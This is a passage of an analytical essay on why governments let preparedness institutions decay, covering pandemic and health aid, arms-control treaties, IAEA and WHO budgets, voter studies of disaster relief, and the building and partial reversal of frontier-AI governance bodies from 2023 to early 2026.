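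Nearly three-quarters of the fall in health aid since 2021 came before 2025, as emergency programmes ended. Much of this happened because countries no longer needed billions of vaccine doses. The rest of the fall did more lasting damage because it took aid below its pre-pandemic level. It came mostly from the United States, which had been providing about 35 per cent of the world total. American health aid fell by 67 per cent in 2025, or more than $9 billion, according to Think Global Health (2025). Olson's theory predicts that any system that depends on one large funder will be vulnerable to that funder's cuts.

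Other donors also cut back, including France, Germany and Britain, according to the Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025). Britain said it was reducing aid to pay for defence, so rivalry with Russia played an indirect part. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that governments' own aid for health, a narrower measure, will be 29 to 46 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2024, which would return it to its 2008 level.

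Before the pandemic, only roughly $400 million a year of this money went to preparedness, about 1 per cent of health aid. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2023), a study by the Seattle institute, counted $1.8 billion for preparedness in 2020 and 2021 together, and $37.8 billion for responding to COVID-19. Donors more than doubled their yearly spending on preparedness, but they spent 21 times as much on the response.

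Some of what people call neglect is a failure to build anything. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that an American plan to spend $88.2 billion on preparedness produced less than $1 billion. A reader replied that Congress had never passed the plan. The post's other examples came closer to their planned funding. The Pandemic Fund had received about what donors promised, and the European authority for emergency medicines had about three-quarters of its planned budget with two years to go.

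### The White House pandemic offices

American presidents have repeatedly set up offices to coordinate the response to epidemics and biological attacks, and their successors have repeatedly closed them.

| Office | Opened | Closed or emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Health security adviser on the National Security Council staff | 1998 | 2001, under a new president |
| Biodefence staff of the Homeland Security Council | After the attacks of 2001 | 2009, under a new president |
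| Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense | After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 | May 2018, under a new national security adviser |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | 2023, under a law of December 2022 | 2025, under a new president |

Most of the openings followed a shock, which fits the pattern of panic and neglect. The closures followed changes of leadership rather than a set number of years without a crisis. The 2009 closure came in the year of the H1N1 influenza pandemic. In 2018 the head of the directorate left the same week the Congolese government declared an Ebola outbreak. An incoming team wants a simpler organisation chart, and an office its predecessors created is easy to remove.

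The effect of each closure is less clear. The 2018 reorganisation moved most of the staff into a larger directorate, and Tim Morrison, who later ran it, insisted that they kept doing the same work. President Joe Biden restored the separate directorate in January 2021, and Congress then tried to make the function permanent by writing a new office into law. By 2025 that office was "virtually shuttered", in the words of McKillop and colleagues, which shows that in practice the president decides whether to staff an office even when the law requires it to exist.

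### WHO's budget and the American withdrawal

WHO's money comes partly from dues that its members must pay and partly from voluntary gifts, most of which donors reserve for particular projects. Members held the dues almost flat in cash terms from the early 1990s. Dues were about $840 million for the two years 2000–01 and about $960 million for 2022–23, a fall of around a third after inflation. Gifts increased WHO's total budget several times over in the same period, but by 2020 dues made up less than a fifth of it, so WHO could choose how to spend a smaller share of its money.

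COVID-19 led to better funding for the WHO. In 2022 members agreed to raise their dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget by 2030–31, and they approved increases of 20 per cent for 2024–25 and again for 2026–27. They approved the second increase five years after the pandemic began and despite the American decision to leave, which suggests that their attention had not faded.

Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from WHO in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, supplying almost $1.3 billion in 2022–23, or roughly 15 per cent of its income. It left about $260 million in dues unpaid for 2024 and 2025, although it had promised, in the 1948 resolution that reserved its right to leave, to pay what it owed for the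 current year.

WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff, more than 2,000 posts, by mid-2026. The American withdrawal caused only part of this, because other donors also cut their funding. The United States lost its vote in the World Health Assembly, and its government now relies on agreements with individual countries for news of outbreaks.

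The US withdrawal from WHO was political opposition, since the president ordered it on the first day of his term and gave his reasons. He cited WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform. He also complained that China paid far less than the United States, so rivalry was part of the argument.

### The end of two arms treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit. Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

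Rivalry is the main explanation. Democratic and Republican administrations both accused Russia of violating the treaty, and NATO's members backed the accusation. Domestic politics also affected the outcome. Barack Obama chose to stay in the treaty and press Russia to comply, while Donald Trump's advisers included long-standing opponents of arms control.

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each from 2018. Much of it stopped operating well before it expired. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never restarted them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 to discourage American aid to Ukraine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, but said it would keep to the limits. The Federation of American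 Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American government assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States wanted a new agreement that would cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and restrain China's growing arsenal. China refused to join, saying that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

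New START was still getting political attention shortly before it expired. Two Senate committees held hearings on it in the final two months, and Democrats introduced resolutions calling for talks with Russia. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) also points out that earlier agreements had support from both American parties, though 26 Republican senators voted against New START in 2010.

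Russia's foreign minister said after the expiry that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, so the immediate loss was of information more than restraint. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that without shared data and regular talks, each side will plan for the worst. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A statement like this sets no limits and includes nothing that inspectors could verify.

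### A failed conference and the last security summit

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. When the conference's president proposed a smaller agreement on procedure, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

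Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. Despite these disputes, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together in 2026 to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, a subject on which their shared interest outweighed their differences.

A failed review conference is weak evidence of neglect as defined here. The treaty remains in force with 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), and inspectors don't need a final document to do their work. If the failures eventually lead countries to doubt the bargain and leave the treaty, that would be a much more serious loss. So far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003.

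The nuclear security summits are closer to a case of fading attention. Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in 2010 to discuss keeping uranium and plutonium away from terrorists, and leaders met again in 2012, 2014 and 2016. About a dozen countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium during these years. The summits also helped bring a stronger treaty on guarding nuclear material into force in May 2016, eleven years after states agreed on it.

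Leaders had planned the 2016 summit as the last and handed the work to the IAEA, the UN and other bodies. Some of it continued at regular IAEA conferences, but ministers attended those instead of presidents, and countries announced uranium removals less often. This was partly a result of success, since countries with little material left had fewer removals to announce. Rivalry also contributed. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, and a partnership against nuclear terrorism that it had led with the United States stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

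### The IAEA's frozen budget

From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members kept its regular budget almost flat after inflation. During that time its inspectors started inspecting nuclear plants in former Soviet republics, checked that South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and began work under the Additional Protocol. In 2003 members agreed to a one-time increase above inflation, mostly for inspections, and the budget has since grown slowly to a little over €400 million a year. The amount of nuclear material under inspection rose by about a third between 2010 and the early 2020s, to more than 225,000 times the amount that might be enough for one bomb.

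None of the three causes explains the freeze well. The IAEA got intense attention after the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, and again before the 2003 war. Its largest contributors supported its inspections, and the United States often gave extra money voluntarily. But these contributors held UN bodies in general to zero real growth, and developing countries resisted more money for inspections unless technical aid also grew. As punctuated equilibrium predicts, the budget stayed frozen because changing it required a bargain that nobody urgently wanted.

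A flat budget with more material to inspect doesn't prove that inspection got worse, because cameras, electronic seals and satellite images let each inspector cover more, and the IAEA now concentrates its visits where it sees the most risk. Loss of access has threatened its work more than the flat budget has. Iran suspended most cooperation after the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a larger budget would not have let inspectors in.

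### Institutions that lasted

IAEA inspections have nevertheless continued for more than sixty years, through the Cold War and several wars in the Middle East. Member states fund most inspections through compulsory dues. Inspectors have nuclear material to count every week, and countries usually have to accept inspections to buy reactors or fuel.

The nuclear operators' peer reviews have lasted since 1979 in the United States and since 1989 worldwide. Companies pay dues to INPO, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Plant managers and their insurer also still need its findings. Both INPO and its international counterpart expanded their work after later accidents.

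The network that detects nuclear tests has survived even though its parent treaty, the test ban of 1996, has never entered into force. The treaty requires ratification by 44 specific countries, but eight have never ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. A preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built and certified more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. They measure earth tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Signatories fund it through dues of about $130 million a year in total, and tsunami warning centres use its data every day. At the failed 2026 conference, the United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty, but the final draft kept it and praised the network, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

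All of these bodies have daily work, dues or industry money, and users who would notice if the output stopped. But they are on this list because they lasted, so Geddes's warning applies, and the same features may be common among institutions that declined. New START had daily work. Its parties carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices, and military planners on both sides used the information. But it had only two parties, so a quarrel between them was enough to end it. WHO also has daily work, and almost every government uses it. It lost its largest funder but still has more than 190 members.

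Dues protect a body from a sudden loss of income as long as its members stay and keep paying, but they also give every large contributor a reason to oppose budget growth, as both the IAEA and WHO found.

The American preparedness grants suggest that users can organise more easily against a programme's abolition than against a gradual loss of funding. When the White House proposed abolishing the hospital programme in 2025, Congress kept it, and when the administration cancelled pandemic grants, states sued and got most of their money back. But over the previous twenty years, the same states and hospitals had not prevented inflation and smaller cuts from taking half or more of the grants' value.

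## Experiments and voting data on why prevention is undervalued

Budget records show that preparedness often loses funding, but not whether voters want the cuts. In the earlier example of a four-year term, an official who weighed the odds correctly would still have funded the programme, so something else must explain the neglect. Researchers have looked for explanations in election results, people's reactions to near misses, and how soon households stop buying insurance after a flood.

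### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 US counties. They classified payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, as relief, and spending on flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. They compared each county with itself at other elections and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the result.

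The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, and nationally the government spent about $27,000 on relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief. Voters also did not clearly punish the president's party for disaster damage. If they had, prevention would have helped the party indirectly by sparing it some of the blame.

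Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness. Spending 1 per cent more on it, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles, adjusted for interest and for wear on the projects, raised the estimate to about $15 for each dollar. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

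The $15 figure is very uncertain. The standard error on the damage estimate implies savings of roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent in a single cycle, though even the low end exceeds the cost. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones.

The study is less clear about why voters behaved this way. One possible reason is that the benefits of prevention arrive under a later president. But projects that began and ended within one term earned no votes either, though their benefits may still have come after the term ended. Larger projects earned no more votes than small ones.

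Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, not when it paid for public goods such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not really test whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them directly. Some of voters' apparent short-sightedness may therefore be a preference for private benefits over public ones, which is closer to Olson's explanation than to a failure of foresight.

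Voters' gratitude for disaster relief also fades. In August 2002, about a month before a federal election, the river Elbe caused the worst flood in modern German history. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a relief fund of €7.1 billion. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) compared the 29 flooded electoral districts with the other 270. Support for Schröder's Social Democrats had moved in parallel in the two groups between 1994 and 1998. In 2002 it was 7 percentage points higher in the flooded districts than their earlier trend implied. About a quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and by 2009 the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

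Most of the flooded districts were in eastern Germany, where another campaign issue might have helped the party, but polls show that its lead there opened up only once the flood began. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their result as an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, because the aid was unusually large, visible and well timed. They did not measure whether voters reward prevention. But if most of voters' gratitude for a rescue on this scale fades within three years, a government that strengthens flood defences early in its term probably can't expect much credit at the next election.

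### Asking voters what they want

Voters may want prevention but not reward it if they never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent said the government should put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent said the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned the distinction, 30 per cent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33 per cent brought up relief.

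The survey included an experiment about a governor seeking re-election. Each respondent rated four versions of the governor, covering every combination of increasing or not increasing spending on prevention and on relief. Respondents read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

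Gilens and colleagues repeated some of the questions in 2023 to check whether COVID-19 had caused these answers. Respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief. But support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.0 points for relief, so some of the support in 2021 may have been temporary.

Survey respondents can favour prevention without facing any consequences, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums dealing only with natural disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislature-referred measures on any subject at general elections over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put the disaster measures slightly below the average. Some of these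 votes also followed a disaster, which may have raised support. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters are generally hostile to prevention.

The two American studies can both be right. Healy and Malhotra measured the votes of people who might never have heard of a flood-control project in their county, whereas Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had done. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, gives some support to the idea that visibility matters. It paid 57 communities to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders, which made the work more visible. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other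 ways.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, which leaves voters with no record of it to reward.

### When a near miss reassures people

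Experiments suggest that people often find a near miss reassuring, though it should be a useful warning because it reveals a danger without doing the harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to judge a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or developed a fault and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager much the same after the near miss as after the success.

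In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover in bad weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risk. The researchers argue that near misses make a danger feel smaller even to people who know the odds. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to a particular case and too little to how often things go wrong in general.

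*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) also found that people who knew of a near miss were less likely to protect themselves. According to a research summary on Newswise, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

The way a near miss is described can determine whether people then take more risk or less. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in the storm season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after a near miss if they understood it as a disaster that did not occur, which makes it look like evidence of resilience. They took more precautions if they understood it as a disaster that almost happened, which makes the escape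 look like luck.

Visible damage seems to make people more likely to see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability rather than resilience. In an experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), a near miss without bad consequences made people more optimistic and less likely to prepare for a hurricane, but one with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses, and *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that helps predict which interpretation someone will make.

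After the American nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, an official could say that the safeguards had worked, and a critic could say that the alarms had nearly started a war. The experiments suggest that the official's description would reduce pressure for reform, but testing that would require records of how officials and legislators described the alarms to one another.

It is sometimes reasonable to find a near miss reassuring. The rover experiment gave participants the odds, so earlier luck gave them no new information. But nobody knows the odds that a false alarm will start a nuclear war, so an alarm that officers catch is some evidence that the checks work. It is also evidence that false alarms happen, and it is a mistake to consider only the evidence that the checks work.

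These experiments mostly used imaginary situations and individuals who had little to lose. Governments decide in groups, where someone may insist on the less comforting description. Organisations can encourage people to do so. In later experiments, messages that stressed accountability and a project's importance led business students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically.

### How long a flood stays in mind

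American home insurance doesn't cover floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government publishes maps of the areas at risk and sets the price, which doesn't depend on whether the home has flooded before. A jump in purchases after a flood is therefore a reasonable sign that people have become more worried.

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases across the United States for 18 years, covering 643 floods that the president declared disasters. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by up to 9 per cent, then steadily declined. After nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pattern repeated after another flood. The rise was modest compared with the number of people without cover. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on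 Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, cite estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to flooding are uninsured.

One more flood adds little to decades of local records, so owners who used all the available information should hardly have reacted. News coverage also raised purchases. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the increase lasted six years. These owners reacted just as strongly when the flooded community's flood history differed from their own, which suggests that they responded more to the coverage than to its relevance to them.

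The decline could come from forgetting or from people moving house. Gallagher had only totals for each community, so he could not tell which owners had dropped their policies. Purchases returned to normal faster in places with growing populations, and a model based on migration rates could reproduce the pattern. Institutions could similarly lose their memory of a crisis as staff who lived through it leave and their successors know about it only from files.

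Gallagher suggests that more people would stay insured if policies lasted several years or renewed automatically. The case for creating a permanent institution soon after a disaster is similar, because the institution can preserve a decision that people might not make again five years later. But locking in a decision can also preserve a mistake, since most owners pay 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected losses, and some who buy in alarm may not need the insurance.

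Public priorities may change faster than insurance does. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra treat this as a sign of fading interest, but the later question counted only one priority instead of two, which exaggerates the fall, and some repairs had been finished by then.

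The levees are a clearer case of neglect. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on them and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit.

Katrina also helped a flood-prevention measure in California, 3,000 kilometres away. In January 2005, before the hurricane, experts had called the weak levees of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In November 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64 per cent in favour. Supporters had cited Katrina on the ballot paper. A majority of voters in Los Angeles County backed the measure, although most of the spending would not directly protect them.

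### From floods to treaties

There is fairly strong evidence that American presidents gained votes from disaster relief but not from preparedness, at least for natural disasters between 1988 and 2004. It is harder to show that this led officials to spend too little on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending, excluding fire department grants, fell from $1.41 to $0.53. We would expect these changes if officials were responding to the electoral incentive, but Healy and Malhotra attribute the final drop in preparedness spending to a shift of attention towards terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the government spent heavily on airport security, a form of prevention that passengers could see.

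Floods are also far more common than nuclear wars and severe pandemics, so researchers can study many of them. People might forget a rarer danger more completely because nothing reminds them of it, or they might remember it longer because it frightened them more. We can't tell from the flood data which is more likely. How well relief can substitute for prevention also depends on the hazard. Governments can win votes by helping people through an epidemic, but relief after a nuclear war would be a very poor substitute for preventing it.

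Election results are even less relevant to how governments negotiate treaties. A treaty on reporting accidents sends no money to any county, few voters know it exists, and some of the governments that must agree to it do not face competitive elections. None of these studies tests whether voters reward leaders for signing such a treaty or punish them for leaving one.

The findings may apply more directly to institutions' funding than to treaties. A flood policy lapses unless the owner renews it, and a grant programme similarly needs a new decision from the legislature each year, while most treaties continue until a member decides to leave. If governments forget as households do, yearly budgets should suffer sooner than treaty obligations. Insurance purchases did rise and fall as Downs's issue-attention cycle describes, but a household decides alone whether to buy insurance. A legislature has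 committees, permanent staff and lobbyists, any of whom may have their own reasons to remember the last disaster.

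## AI institutions built before a disaster, 2023 to early 2026

Most of the institutions described so far came after people had died or countries had nearly gone to war. Between 2023 and early 2026, governments set up bodies and passed laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), although no AI system had yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or SARS. The period is therefore a good test of whether warnings can prompt governments to act the way a crisis does.

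### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, a faster start than any earlier app, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy. The British government at first changed little, and said in a March 2023 policy paper that it would be "premature" to regulate the new kind of model. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's latest, but no leading company paused.

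On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's executives did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the public had not been thinking much about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too soon to set up institutions for AI.

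The three company heads met Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that month and urged Britain to lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November. The 29 signatories of its declaration included the United States, China and the European Union. They noted particular risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The summit also commissioned a regular scientific report, which Bengio came to chair, and began a series of summits.

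Britain turned an existing taskforce into the first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own. The British institute came 11 months after ChatGPT's release and five months after the extinction statement. The lag is better measured from ChatGPT's release, because the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce before the statement appeared.

### Why a warning was enough

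Earlier warnings about AI had produced no such institutions. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger that year. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", and Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed. Unlike these books and speeches, ChatGPT gave ministers and voters something they could try for themselves.

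The warnings of 2023 also came from people who were building the technology. A company head who says their own product could be catastrophic is harder to dismiss than an outside critic. Sceptics reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is, and that companies can influence the rules by helping to plan a summit. The speed of the British response doesn't show whether concern or self-interest mattered more to the companies, since ministers would probably have listened either way.

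Much of the response also came from existing ideas. In 2018 the Lords committee had proposed an international summit, and the government modelled the taskforce on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. Sunak wanted economic growth and a role for Britain outside the European Union, and hosting a summit served both aims. Kingdon's three streams therefore fit the British case well. The institute also needed no legislation and imposed no duties on companies.

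Open debate about AI gave specialists more time to prepare than they had before Hiroshima. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, contrasts the secrecy around the bomb with the public discussion of AI's dangers. In the 1940s Bohr could share his worries with only a few people.

It is less clear that fear of extinction drove the public debate. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards, pieces about risk increasingly dealt with concrete, short-term problems rather than hypothetical or existential ones. The results are preliminary and cover one country, but they suggest that politicians were following a debate others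 had started.

### Promises and laws

| Result | Agreed | Months after ChatGPT | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | October 2023 | 11 | Report the largest training runs and their safety tests |
| British AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 11 | Nothing, since testing was voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 18 | Publish safety frameworks, by their own promise |
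| EU AI Act | March 2024, in force that August | 15, then 20 | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | 34 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York's frontier AI law | December 2025 | 37 | Much the same, with faster reporting |

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI promised to write and follow frameworks for keeping the risks of their models tolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, so the summit spread an existing practice. No standing body could enforce these promises, so they are not an institution in the sense used here.

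The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The original text dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems. Negotiators then created a stricter category for models that could pose "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which covered only a handful of models at the time. As with the American atomic energy law of 1946, legislators could add new rules to a bill already under discussion, and they changed it a good deal.

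The strictest early proposal in the United States was a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a narrower law a year later. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

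New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office to oversee developers. Most of the law's requirements take effect in 2027.

The state laws came while the federal government was moving the other way. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory, in which people who lose in one venue try another. California was an unusually good venue because many of the leading companies are based there, but even a reporting law passed only after a veto and a weaker second draft. Warnings were enough for governments to create advisory and testing bodies within a year, while most laws that put duties on companies took longer or started from older drafts.

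### The turn from safety to opportunity

The first large reversal came on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Developers no longer had to report large training runs to the federal government. This was the clearest loss of authority in the period, and Trump could do it alone because Congress had never written the reporting requirement into law.

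The third summit, the "AI Action Summit", took place in Paris three weeks later. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it was more a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it. The American safety institute was left out, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Britain said it refused because the text included too little about national security and global governance, so a refusal to sign did not always mean less concern about safety. China, which had declined to sign the Seoul declaration, signed the one in Paris.

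Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change narrowed the institute's work to national security and removed civil society's concerns from its scope. That scope still included some of the dangers that had worried people at Bletchley, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because these are security problems.

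The American change was more openly political. Axios reported in late May 2025 that the new name would keep the word "safety", but on 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards had always been voluntary, and the news site FedScoop found that its main role was largely unchanged.

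Before winning Britain's July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for not legislating. Kyle then became technology secretary, but by early 2026 the government had still not passed a law on frontier AI. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies.

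In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The final version delayed these rules by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The postponement is therefore better described as a longer wait before the rules take effect than as neglect, unless the EU postpones the same rules again.

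India called the fourth summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit" and emphasised how countries could share AI's benefits. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) interprets the change in summit titles from safety to action to impact, and the renaming of the institutes, as a move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. It adds that each change had its own cause. Delhi's had much to do with the host, since poorer countries had reason to worry about missing out on the technology. The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley also survived, and its 2026 edition, published the same month, kept "safety" in its title.

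The reversal seems to combine Downs's third stage, in which people realise how much they would have to give up for a solution, with open opposition from a new American government. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court. Rivalry with China gave officials another reason to avoid anything that might slow American companies. Fading attention explains little of the reversal, because interest in AI kept growing.

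### Budgets, staff and access

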